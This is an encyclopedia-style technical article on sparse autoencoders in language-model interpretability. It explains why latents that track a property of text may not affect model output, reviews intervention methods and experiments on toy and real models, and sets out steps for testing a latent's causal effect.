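# Causal and merely correlated latents in sparse autoencoders, and training objectives that favour causal ones

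## Sparse autoencoders, and what makes a latent causal

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a combination of a few active units drawn from a large set. Researchers call these units latents, or features. Many latents switch on for something a person can name, such as a topic, a language or a part of speech, so people use them to describe what a model represents and change them to alter what the model does. However, a latent that is correlated with a topic, switching on reliably whenever a text mentions it, may still have almost no effect on the words the model produces. A latent is causally relevant if changing its activation changes the model's output. The standard training objective for SAEs does not distinguish causally relevant latents from merely correlated ones, and since 2024 several groups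 have proposed objectives that do.

### From activations to latents

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector at each token's position, called the residual stream. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in SAE research, each activation has 768 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

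Interpreting a model neuron by neuron works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) sets out a common hypothesis about the cause, called superposition. Under this hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space, and these directions do not line up with single neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions.

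The usual design has two parts. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and an SAE with $n$ latents, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the encoder and decoder as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

Here $z$ holds the activations of the $n$ latents, and the SAE learns the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no latent has a negative activation. The output $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. Usually $n$ is far larger than $d$. For example, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

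With that many latents an SAE could copy its input without finding any structure in it, so the objective has to limit how many latents are active at once. One way is to add a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction, which training averages over many tokens. The other term is the L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activations times a constant $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ drives more activations to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should stay large. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this shrinkage in a toy model by refitting the sizes of the active latents without changing which ones were active. The sizes rose by 22.5 per cent in an SAE with an L1 penalty and hardly changed in one without.

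The alternative is to keep only the $k$ largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty, and it directly fixes L0, the average number of latents active on one token. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. The SAE error term, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The language model stays fixed while the SAE is trained.

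### Reading and writing

Each latent has two vectors attached to it. Its row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines when it switches on: the encoder takes the inner product of that row with the incoming activation, and the latent is active if the result is high enough. Its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the decoder direction $d_j$, determines what it contributes to the rebuilt activation. Writing the decoder as a sum makes this plain:

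$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j.$$

The encoder reads from the activation and the decoder writes to it. Neither formula requires a latent's reading vector and writing vector to match. Bal notes that researchers often count a known direction as recovered if some decoder direction points nearly the same way. That comparison tests only the writing vector, not whether the latent ever activates when the feature is present.

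Labels, however, are usually based on the inputs that activate a latent. There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so a second language model writes the labels. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, in which the model receives texts on which a latent is highly active and texts on which it is not, then names what the active ones have in common. To score the label, a language model marks which texts in a set contain the named concept, and the researcher checks how well the marks agree with the latent's activations. One latent labelled "Byzantine Empire" is active on passages about Constantinople and the Eastern Roman Empire in English, French and Spanish. This is good evidence about what activates the latent, but no evidence about how the latent affects the output. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects that people who use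 such labels to choose latents for intervention assume that what activates a latent reflects its effect on the output.

### Changing a latent

Finding out what a latent does requires changing its activation $z_j$ and observing the effect on the output. The basic interventions differ only in the value they substitute for $z_j$. Because the decoder adds up the latents' directions, each scaled by its activation, changing $z_j$ moves the reconstructed activation only along $d_j$.

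| Intervention | New value of the latent | Change to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | $-z_j\,d_j$ |
| Mean ablation | a reference average $r$ | $(r - z_j)\,d_j$ |
| Clamping | a chosen constant $c$ | $(c - z_j)\,d_j$ |
| Patching | the value $z_j'$ from another prompt | $(z_j' - z_j)\,d_j$ |
| Steering | $z_j + s$ | $s\,d_j$ |

Ablation removes a latent's contribution to test what the model loses without it. Zero ablation changes nothing where the latent is already inactive. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

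Clamping holds the latent at one value throughout a forward pass, regardless of the text. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, clamp the latent between the encoder and the decoder on every token, at values from the negative of its largest observed magnitude up to that magnitude. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations, and it works even when the text has not activated the latent. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, express the steering strength as a multiple of the largest latent activation on the prompt, which makes strengths easier to compare.

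Patching is more selective than ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt, saves an activation, and inserts it at the same place during a run on the Colosseum prompt. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the inserted activation carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the swap preserves those properties, whereas ablation would remove them too. The experimenter can swap the value of a single latent in the same way. *PatchLens* (2026) presents patching as an application of causal mediation analysis, which sets an intermediate variable to the value it would have had under a different input.

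The handling of the SAE's reconstruction error affects all of these. The SAE does not rebuild the activation perfectly, so replacing $x$ with an edited $\hat{x}$ both changes the latent and drops the error term. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) keeps the error term by adding only the change in the table's last column to the original activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two reconstructions, one with the latent and one without it. With either method, only the latent differs between the runs.

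### Four claims about a latent

Someone who calls a unit "the French latent" may mean any of the following.

1. Its activation tracks a property of the text, here that the text is French.
2. Changing its activation changes the model's output.
3. The change is the one that the label predicts, so that raising the latent makes the model write French.
4. The change is the same from one context to another.

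Only the tracking claim follows from activating texts. The rest require interventions, and a latent can pass one of these tests while failing another.

Guo and colleagues give an example in which how well a latent tracks a task does not match how much it affects the output. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical test associated 39 latents with the task. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changes this probability, while zeroing the 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though the change to the activation is only about a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked the example after their main analysis, so it shows only that such cases occur. It also suggests that the size of an edit is not a reliable measure of its effect, and later measurements support this.

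Shu and colleagues tested the effect claim on many latents at once, using reading-comprehension questions that an instruction-tuned version of the same model answered correctly. In each test, they zeroed half as many latents as were active on the last token. The model still gave the exact answer 98.2 per cent of the time when they zeroed the latents with the lowest estimated influence on the answer, but only 30.6 per cent of the time when they zeroed those with the highest. A latent's activity on a question is therefore weak evidence that it matters to the answer.

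A latent can have a real effect that differs from the one its label describes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a unit that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Both observations fit a unit for trade wars and bidding wars, but a label based only on the activating texts would mislead anyone who tried to steer with it. The same group took 100 latents from SAEs on a smaller Gemma model and compared the label from activating texts with a second label, based on the tokens to which the decoder direction gives the highest and lowest scores. The two labels were similar for 41 latents. For 23 others the second label was a broader version of the first, for another 23 the labels described different but complementary aspects, and for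 the remaining 13 they had no clear relation.

Part of the mismatch arises because a language model's output at each position predicts the next token, while the text that activates a latent comes before that token. Arad and colleagues steered with a latent that is strongly active on the word "primary". Moderate steering had no meaningful effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Someone who expected the model to output "primary" would have called the latent inert or broken. When Menon and colleagues test a latent that is active on adjectives, they allow for this by looking for an effect on the kind of word that comes next.

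Removing a latent rarely changes the logits in a consistent direction across contexts. Hoang and colleagues tested this with three kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, removing each latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active and comparing the resulting logit changes. Among latents that a separate procedure had selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in, they found a single shared direction for 5 of 7,715 in the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in the third SAE. Many of the other latents fitted none of the patterns in the test, so it is less clear how latents behave when their effects don't share a direction.

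A latent can fail this test and still be important. In one task the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words, and the model had to supply the right label. Hoang and colleagues found nine latents in the TopK SAE that were active on nearly all the examples. Removing all nine cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. None of the first nine had a consistent direction of effect. One would expect this of a latent that supports copying, because copying "apple" has to raise one logit and copying "car" another. A fixed description of such a latent's effect on the vocabulary would be wrong, even though the latent does the same job each time.

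A claim that a latent has an effect must also name the output affected, since a latent that matters to one output may be irrelevant to another. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a physics model, first requires a latent to track the intended concept and not some correlated nuisance. It then tests the latent's causal relevance to one named output of the model. The latent passes only if its effect is large enough, specific to the concept, and greater than that of control latents with matching firing rates.

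### Why the standard loss does not favour causal latents

The standard loss depends only on $x$, $\hat{x}$ and $z$, and not on anything the model computes after the SAE's layer. Suppose two models share every weight up to that layer and differ completely beyond it. They produce the same activations on the same text, so SAEs trained on them from the same starting point receive identical data and gradients and learn identical latents. Ablating one of those latents might change one model's output drastically and leave the other's untouched. Because the loss is the same in both cases, it cannot reward a latent for having an effect, for having the effect its label describes, or for having the same effect everywhere. It does encourage tracking indirectly, because activations vary with the text and a sparse code for them tends to consist of units that do too.

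The difference is easy to put in symbols. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the error, $F$ some output of the model and $g$ the gradient of $F$ with respect to the activation. For small errors,

$$\text{reconstruction loss} = \lVert e \rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{squared change in the output} \approx (g \cdot e)^2.$$

The reconstruction loss counts an error equally in every direction. The output changes only to the extent that the error points along $g$.

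For example, suppose the activation consists of two non-negative numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with mean squares 9 and 1, and the model's output is $10x_2$. The SAE has one latent and no bias terms, and it must keep one coordinate exactly and replace the other with zero.

| Coordinate kept | Rebuilt activation | Mean squared reconstruction error | Mean squared output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $(x_1, 0)$ | 1 | 100 |
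| $x_2$ | $(0, x_2)$ | 9 | 0 |

Keeping $x_1$ and dropping $x_2$ gives a reconstruction error of 1 and an output error of $10^2 \times 1 = 100$. Keeping $x_2$ instead gives a reconstruction error of 9 and no output error. Training on reconstruction loss therefore selects $x_1$, even though the output does not depend on it. The resulting latent tracks $x_1$ perfectly, but ablating it with the error term kept in place does not change the output. The factor of 10 has no effect on which variable is selected. If it were 1,000, the output error from keeping $x_1$ would rise to a million, and the SAE would still learn the same latent. Training on the output error would select $x_2$, which is the idea behind end-to-end SAEs.

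Real SAEs have thousands or millions of latents, and one with enough room would keep both coordinates. A perfect reconstruction leaves the model's output unchanged. Gao and colleagues found that, with L0 fixed, larger SAEs had lower reconstruction error, and the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and those from the reconstructed activations fell along with it, following a power law. Reconstruction error is therefore a useful guide, but the part of the activations that SAEs miss can matter a good deal. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

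Good reconstruction also does not guarantee that the latents correspond to anything the model uses. Gao and colleagues point to the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each point in activation space its own latent, but it would reveal no structure.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, raise the general worry that an SAE may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the structure of the network's computation. They grant that this would not be a problem if activations were built from a small, finite set of true features, because an SAE that minimised reconstruction error would then find them all. But larger and sparser SAEs keep splitting latents into more specific ones, each covering a smaller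 portion of the data. Each split can lower the reconstruction loss even if later layers don't use the distinction, and it takes up capacity that could have gone to another latent. In GPT-2 small, they also found a direction with little functional importance that a standard SAE still represented faithfully, much like $x_1$ in the example.

For anyone who wants to intervene on a model, the SAE's failure to represent $x_2$ is a more serious problem than its inclusion of $x_1$. A latent like the one for $x_1$ does little harm once an ablation shows that it isn't causal, because the researcher can then ignore it. But ranking the finished SAE's latents can't identify $x_2$, because none of them represents it.

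## Controlled experiments in which matching latents had little or no effect

The latent for $x_1$ in that example was hypothetical, but Menon and colleagues found latents that seemed to behave like it in very small transformers trained on artificial languages. They could check each latent against the language's formal grammar, which gives a complete list of the variables that determine the next word. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text, so a latent's label there is always partly a guess.

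### Three languages with known rules

The simplest of the languages, Dyck-2, consists of correctly nested brackets of two types, such as "( [ ] )". Continuing a string correctly requires keeping track of which brackets are still open.

Expr is a language of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its arguments. Its operators take one, two or three arguments, and its operands are single digits. A parser needs only a counter of the expressions still to come. The counter starts at 1, and a token that takes $n$ arguments changes it by $n-1$, with $n=0$ for a digit. In "+ 3 4", for example, the counter rises to 2 at the plus sign, drops to 1 at the 3 and reaches 0 at the 4, where the expression is complete.

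The third language, which Menon and colleagues call English, has sixty words, ten for each of six parts of speech, and allows only simple subject-verb-object constructions. Its rules limit which part of speech can come next, so that, for instance, only a noun can follow an adjective.

For each language, they trained a transformer with two blocks and 128-dimensional activations. A block combines attention, which moves information between token positions, with a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. More than 99 per cent of the strings each model generated were valid. They trained the SAEs on the output of the first block. The SAEs had between 128 and 1,024 latents, and either an L1 penalty or a TopK rule kept them sparse.

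Menon and colleagues inspected the latents by hand, guessed what each one responded to, and computed the correlation between its activations and the guess. Many of the correlations were very high.

| Language | Property that the latent tracks | Latents in the SAE | $k$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expr | Exactly one more expression to come | 256 | 16 | 0.972 |
| English | Adjectives | 1,024 | 128 | 0.985 |
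| English | Adverbs | 1,024 | 128 | 0.999 |
| English | Verbs | 1,024 | 128 | 0.964 |
| English | Conjunctions | 1,024 | 128 | 0.932 |
| Dyck-2 | Eleven or more open brackets | 1,024 | 128 | 0.924 |

### The clamping tests

In each test, the second block ran on the SAE's reconstruction with one latent clamped. For English, the model generated whole sentences from scratch at each of eleven equally spaced clamp values between minus and plus the latent's maximum over a sample of 1,280 sequences. If the adjective latent controlled what came next, a high clamp should have produced many more nouns. The mix of parts of speech hardly changed, and neither did the share of grammatical sentences. Latents for other parts of speech gave the same result.

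For Expr, they gave the model an unfinished ten-token expression and clamped the counter latent at minus its maximum, at zero, or at its maximum. They expected a high clamp to make the model stop after one more expression, however many were needed. The four reported prompts required 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced exactly those numbers at every clamp value. They report no clamping test on a Dyck-2 latent.

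Menon and colleagues conclude that the counter latent is only correlational. They argue that SAE training should reward causal latents from the start, and they propose an extra loss term to do this. In an appendix, they write that most features have no causal effect under standard SAE training. That is a broad claim to base on one counter latent and a handful of part-of-speech latents, and several other explanations for the null results need checking first.

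### Other explanations for a null result

The Expr latent may have had little effect because the next token rarely depends on how many expressions are still to come. Each rule of the grammar has a fixed probability, so the next token has the same distribution whether one expression is outstanding or eight. The distribution changes only when the count reaches zero and the string must end. A latent for "exactly one to come" could still matter indirectly if the second block's attention used it at the following token to detect that a digit had completed the string, but the model could also detect this in some other way. Menon and colleagues found a latent that is active on the last token of an expression, with a correlation of 0.984. One would expect that latent to control stopping, but their reported tests do not include it.

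The English result does not have this problem, because an adjective completely changes what may come next. The difficulty there is redundancy, since a word's identity determines its part of speech, and the first block's output can carry that identity in many directions besides the adjective latent's. When the adjective latent is clamped high on a noun, the second block may still process the word as that noun. The SAE's settings make this more likely, because it could use up to 128 latents on a 128-entry activation, and 128 independent directions are enough to span the whole space. Training therefore put little pressure on the SAE to gather everything about adjectives into one latent, and clamping one latent left up to 127 others unchanged.

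Testing several latents together would address this. Menon and colleagues found several latents for each part of speech in SAEs trained with their extra loss term, and clamped as many as fifteen adjective latents at once, but the null results come from clamping one latent at a time. In larger models, Hoang and colleagues removed sets of latents together, which lowered accuracy in all twelve combinations of task and SAE type they tried, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. They caution that this does not mean every latent in a set is individually necessary. A set can matter even if removing any one of its latents would change very little.

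Later layers can also compensate for an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later layer appears to take over the function of an attention layer that has been removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler account of such self-repair. They studied four language models judging statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Of 81 later directions they tested, 52 pushed against those neurons, roughly in proportion to the strength of the neurons' signal. This opposition existed before any intervention. Weakening the neurons also weakens the opposition, so the answer changes by less than the neurons had been contributing. An ablation in a deep model can therefore understate what a component does. Menon's models have only one block after the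 SAE, which leaves much less room for such compensation.

Two features of Menon and colleagues' method make their null results stronger. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), which applies SAEs to a physics model, treats the damage from removing a group of latents as a lower bound on how much the model relies on them, partly because the SAE error term stays in place and may hold some of the same information, and partly because attention can recombine information from tokens that the intervention left alone. Menon and colleagues avoided the first problem by dropping the error term and, in the English test, avoided the second by clamping the latent on every token.

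Half of the clamping range is negative, although a latent never takes negative values. Menon and colleagues included these values in case a latent pointed the opposite way from their explanation. In steering experiments on several language models, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found signs that a latent's meaning lies mainly along its positive direction, though the results differed between models. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) argues that clamping a unit far outside its usual range would probably damage the network badly. This is a reason to distrust any effect from a negative clamp, but it can't explain why the negative clamps had no effect, and the zero and positive clamps had none either. If anything, the lack of damage suggests that the second block is insensitive to this direction, or that the change to the activation was small. That change scales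 with the length of the decoder direction, which is unconstrained in an SAE without normalisation.

The SAEs varied greatly in quality. Menon and colleagues measured how often the model still generated a valid string when its second block ran on reconstructed activations. The table gives the average percentages over SAE sizes and sparsity settings, with a range for the L1 SAEs across the same four normalisation methods.

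| Normalisation | Dyck-2 | Expr | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, none | 49.27 | 99.88 | 92.46 |
| TopK, inputs and decoder, with a learned offset | 3.48 | 69.14 | 50.12 |
| TopK, inputs only | 50.02 | 99.76 | 80.79 |
| TopK, inputs and reconstructions | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.37 |
| L1, range | 0.0–0.01 | 0.06–33.31 | 0.01–1.13 |

If an SAE already ruins the model's output, we can't learn anything about a latent by clamping it. Menon and colleagues looked for latents only in SAEs with high reconstruction accuracy, and the latents in the earlier table come from SAEs without normalisation, which did well on Expr and English. Poor reconstruction therefore probably doesn't explain the null results in those two languages. On Dyck-2, however, only about half the strings were valid on average, even with the best settings.

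The variation does limit how far the results generalise. A null result for one SAE's adjective latent may not hold for another's, even on the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features (2025)* reports that SAEs differing only in their random starting point learn partly different latents. The overlap shrinks as the number of latents or $k$ grows, and the SAE with the adjective latent had a very large $k$ and was at the top of Menon's size range. In the particle-physics model, at most 15 per cent of the latents in a group had a close counterpart in the corresponding group from another training run.

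*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers (2026)* independently supports Menon's general point with a different method. It tested whether bracket-sequence transformers use the nesting depth and distance that a simple classifier can read from their activations. Removing the whole subspace that the classifiers relied on had almost no effect on behaviour, so this result did not depend on picking a single latent. The models' behaviour depended more on attention from each closing bracket to the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

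The English test is good evidence that single latents for parts of speech had no visible effect in those SAEs. Calling them "only correlational" goes further, because it assumes that they would also have no effect in combination. The Expr result is weaker evidence, since the grammar gave little reason to expect an effect from that latent.

### Matching latents by direction

Menon and colleagues judged latents by their activations. Bal tested the alternative, matching by decoder direction, in a toy model where the true directions are known exactly. The model compresses 32 input features into 8 numbers and tries to recover them:

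$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Each feature is zero 95 per cent of the time, and the training loss gives earlier features more weight. The trained model drops the ten least important features and represents the other 22, each as a direction in the 8-dimensional space. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on $h$ and paired each feature with the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. Bal counted a feature as recovered if this similarity was at least 0.90.

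For the ablation test, Bal supplied inputs in which only feature $i$ was present and set the matched latent to zero. Ablation specificity compares the drop in that feature's output with the average movement of all the others:

$$\text{specificity}_i = \frac{\text{mean of } \big(\hat{x}_i - \hat{x}_i^{\,\text{ablated}}\big)}{\text{mean over } m \neq i \text{ of } \big|\hat{x}_m - \hat{x}_m^{\,\text{ablated}}\big|}.$$

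A specificity of 100 means the ablation moved the intended output 100 times as much as the average other output. A value near 1 means it moved the intended output about as much as the others. Steering specificity uses the same ratio, but the experimenter forces the latent to a fixed value when the feature is absent, and the numerator is the rise in the feature's output. Bal calls a latent causally inert if it is never active when its matched feature is present.

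In the first runs, 17 of the 22 matched latents were inert in a deliberately poor SAE with $k=13$, compared with 2 of 22 in a good one with $k=4$. The 17 are 77 per cent of all the matches, although Bal's abstract describes them as 77 per cent of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold. Bal's own account identifies only one of the 17 as having passed, with a cosine of 0.92.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with a fully deterministic procedure and repeated the audit.

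| Result of the repeat audit | $k=4$ | $k=13$ |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the latent is inert | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 37.7 | 16.9 |

On a Windows machine, the $k=13$ SAE had 19 recovered features and 4 inert latents, because one borderline case was classified differently. Retraining had a larger effect, raising the share of features recovered at $k=13$ to 82 per cent. In the first runs it had been about 11 per cent, with a median ablation specificity of zero. Bal says that the qualitative finding survived, and inert matches did still exist, but the headline rate depended on the training run.

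Among matches where the latent became active, cosine similarity still correlated with the logarithm of ablation specificity, at 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one. But the inert matches were also close, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998 in the good SAE.

The inert matches occurred because the matching rule ignored sign. When two features are rarely present together, the toy model can store them in opposite directions along one line. Features 1 and 8 were such a pair. One SAE latent pointed almost exactly along feature 1, was active every time feature 1 was present, and had an ablation specificity of 535 for that feature. The rule also picked this latent as the best match for feature 8. Responding to feature 8 would have required a negative activation, which an SAE latent cannot have, so the latent was never active for it. Every inert match in the repeat audit on the reference machine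 had this cause.

Clamping one of these latents to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 with a specificity of 310, and the other four cases scored between 143 and 261. So a negative clamp can have a precise and meaningful effect when the model uses both ends of a direction, which gives some support to Menon's decision to include negative values.

Of the two experiments, only Menon's found correlated latents without an effect. Those latents tracked a property of the text, but clamping them did nothing. Bal's inert latents did not track the matched feature at all, yet steering with them worked very well. Bal's result shows the risk of matching latents to features by direction while ignoring the sign of the cosine. Keeping the sign would have ruled out all five cases. The SAE may still have had a latent for feature 8. Because activations could not be negative, other latents must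 have supplied that direction whenever the SAE reconstructed the feature, but the audit tested only the single best match.

### From toy models to language models

Toy experiments can show that an effect is possible and exactly why it happens. They can't show how common it is in a large model, which has far more features and where the true features are unknown. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) go further and call most synthetic SAE experiments too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. They propose a much larger synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. It reproduces several problems known from language models, including good reconstruction by latents that match the true features poorly. Synthetic data can therefore be informative about real SAEs, but a model with 22 features or sixty words is much smaller than this benchmark.

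The mechanism behind the toy model's antipodal matches may work differently in practice. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that latents active on many tokens in language-model SAEs tend to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each direction has its own latent, a signed match would usually find the right one.

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as beekeeping and cryptography. GPT-2 small has no true directions to compare against, so Bal approximated each one by the difference between average activations on eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. One latent was the nearest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy and law. Only seven concepts met a lowered cosine threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven latents was inert. The median ablation specificity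 of the seven was 1.63, compared with 133.8 in the toy model. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the drop in specificity suggests that the clean effects in the toy model do not carry over, at least with such rough directions.

Larger tests on language models rule out the strongest reading of Menon's result. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated latents tied to a single word and its variants. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model and SAE, this lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating comparable latents did. But the effects were often small. Among latents for ordinary nouns, only 13 per cent changed the logit by more than 0.1.

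Redundancy also varied between SAE families. Cho and colleagues checked whether, after the ablation, the word's rank in a readout from the same layer stayed within twice its previous value. It did for 96 to 98 per cent of latents in the LlamaScope SAEs, but for only 62 to 71 per cent in the GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma-2 models. The two families were trained on different language models, so this comparison alone cannot separate the SAE's influence from the model's.

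Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that latents chosen only for matching a known direction had some effect on Gemma-2-9B's answers, but less than matching latents to which the output was also sensitive. They instructed the model to give false answers to true-or-false questions, and took the direction from a linear classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. Removing latents that aligned with the classifier, but to which the answer was not especially sensitive, flipped 6 per cent of answers. Removing aligned latents to which the answer was sensitive flipped 13 to 27 per cent, depending on how many they removed, and removing random latents flipped 1 per cent. When they ranked latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 8.5 against 12.2 per cent.

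## How to test whether a latent affects the model

These experiments tested latents in different ways, which makes their results harder to compare. Menon and colleagues clamped a latent on every token and discarded the SAE error term. Cho and colleagues subtracted a latent's contribution only where it was active and kept everything else in the activation. Such choices can change the size of a measured effect, and in at least one comparison they reversed its sign. A careful test goes through these steps in order:

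1. State what the intervention should do to the output.
2. Choose the token positions.
3. Choose the baseline for comparison.
4. Choose the value that replaces the latent's activation.
5. Measure the outputs that should change and some that should not.
6. Intervene in the same way on control latents of similar frequency and strength.
7. Repeat the test in many contexts.

### The predicted effect

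A useful prediction names an intervention, an output and a direction of change. For example, Cho and colleagues tested whether removing a latent tied to one word lowers that word's logit by more than removing a comparable latent does. Without a prediction, an experimenter can look through the roughly 256,000 logits of a Gemma model after the intervention, find some that changed, and build an explanation around them. Such an explanation is likely to fail on new text.

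The chosen output must also have room to change. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated latents while Gemma-2-2B judged whether logical expressions were true or false. The model was right only 51 per cent of the time before any ablation, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The near-zero effect they measured is therefore not evidence that the latents are unimportant.

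The best output to measure depends on the latent's layer. On Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found that ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablations in the first quarter. The early ablations caused about 7 to 16 times as much disruption in the layers that followed as the late ones did. A test that measures only one final logit can therefore miss much of an early latent's effect.

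### Token positions

A latent is usually active on many tokens, and its effect can differ between them. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) examines the common practice of measuring this effect at the token where the latent is most active. That token depends on the SAE's activations, so a comparison of two SAEs may measure the same latent at different tokens.

To test how much the choice of token matters, Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same random starting point, changing one training choice each time. The shared start kept each latent roughly comparable across the six. On average, two of the SAEs still had the same top token for only 13.9 per cent of latents, compared with 3.5 per cent if the tokens were drawn at random from those where the latent was active. When Noël measured latents at each SAE's own top tokens, disagreement between SAEs about particular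 latents accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variance in measured effects. At shared tokens, this share was indistinguishable from zero. In a second Gemma model, it fell from 11.9 to 2.4 per cent, or to 6.3 per cent under another rule for choosing the shared tokens.

The choice of token affected the result more than the choice of SAE. Differences between positions within the same latent accounted for 67.4 per cent of the variance, and the place in the text and the strength of the activation explained little of it. Noël trained these SAEs on only 12 million tokens, but the underlying problem also appears in SAEs that Google released for Gemma-2-2B, where pairs of SAEs agreed on the top token for 30 to 48 per cent of their matched latents.

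If the effect changes greatly when the experimenter tests other active tokens, that is a sign of this problem. One remedy is to average over many tokens. Cho and colleagues averaged over every position where the latent was active and left out latents with fewer than five such positions. A comparison between two SAEs should also use the same tokens for both.

Testing a latent only at the last token of a prompt can miss its effect, because attention can carry information forward from earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues found latents that were never active at the last token but still had a non-negligible estimated effect on the answer. Zeroing such a latent at the last token does nothing, even though zeroing it at earlier tokens may change the output.

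Results pooled over positions should exclude the marker that opens a text, because SAEs can reconstruct it very badly. In one released SAE, Noël measured a cosine similarity of 0.44 between the activation and its reconstruction at this position, compared with about 0.93 elsewhere. Including the marker lowered the SAE's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5, which is far worse than predicting the average activation every time.

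### The baseline

Comparing the model's normal output with its output after an ablation in the SAE's reconstruction mixes two effects, as noted earlier. If $F(x)$ is the output when the rest of the model receives activation $x$, the two separate as follows:

$$F(\hat{x}-z_jd_j)-F(x)=\underbrace{\big[F(\hat{x}-z_jd_j)-F(\hat{x})\big]}_{\text{removing the latent}}+\underbrace{\big[F(\hat{x})-F(x)\big]}_{\text{replacing the activation}}.$$

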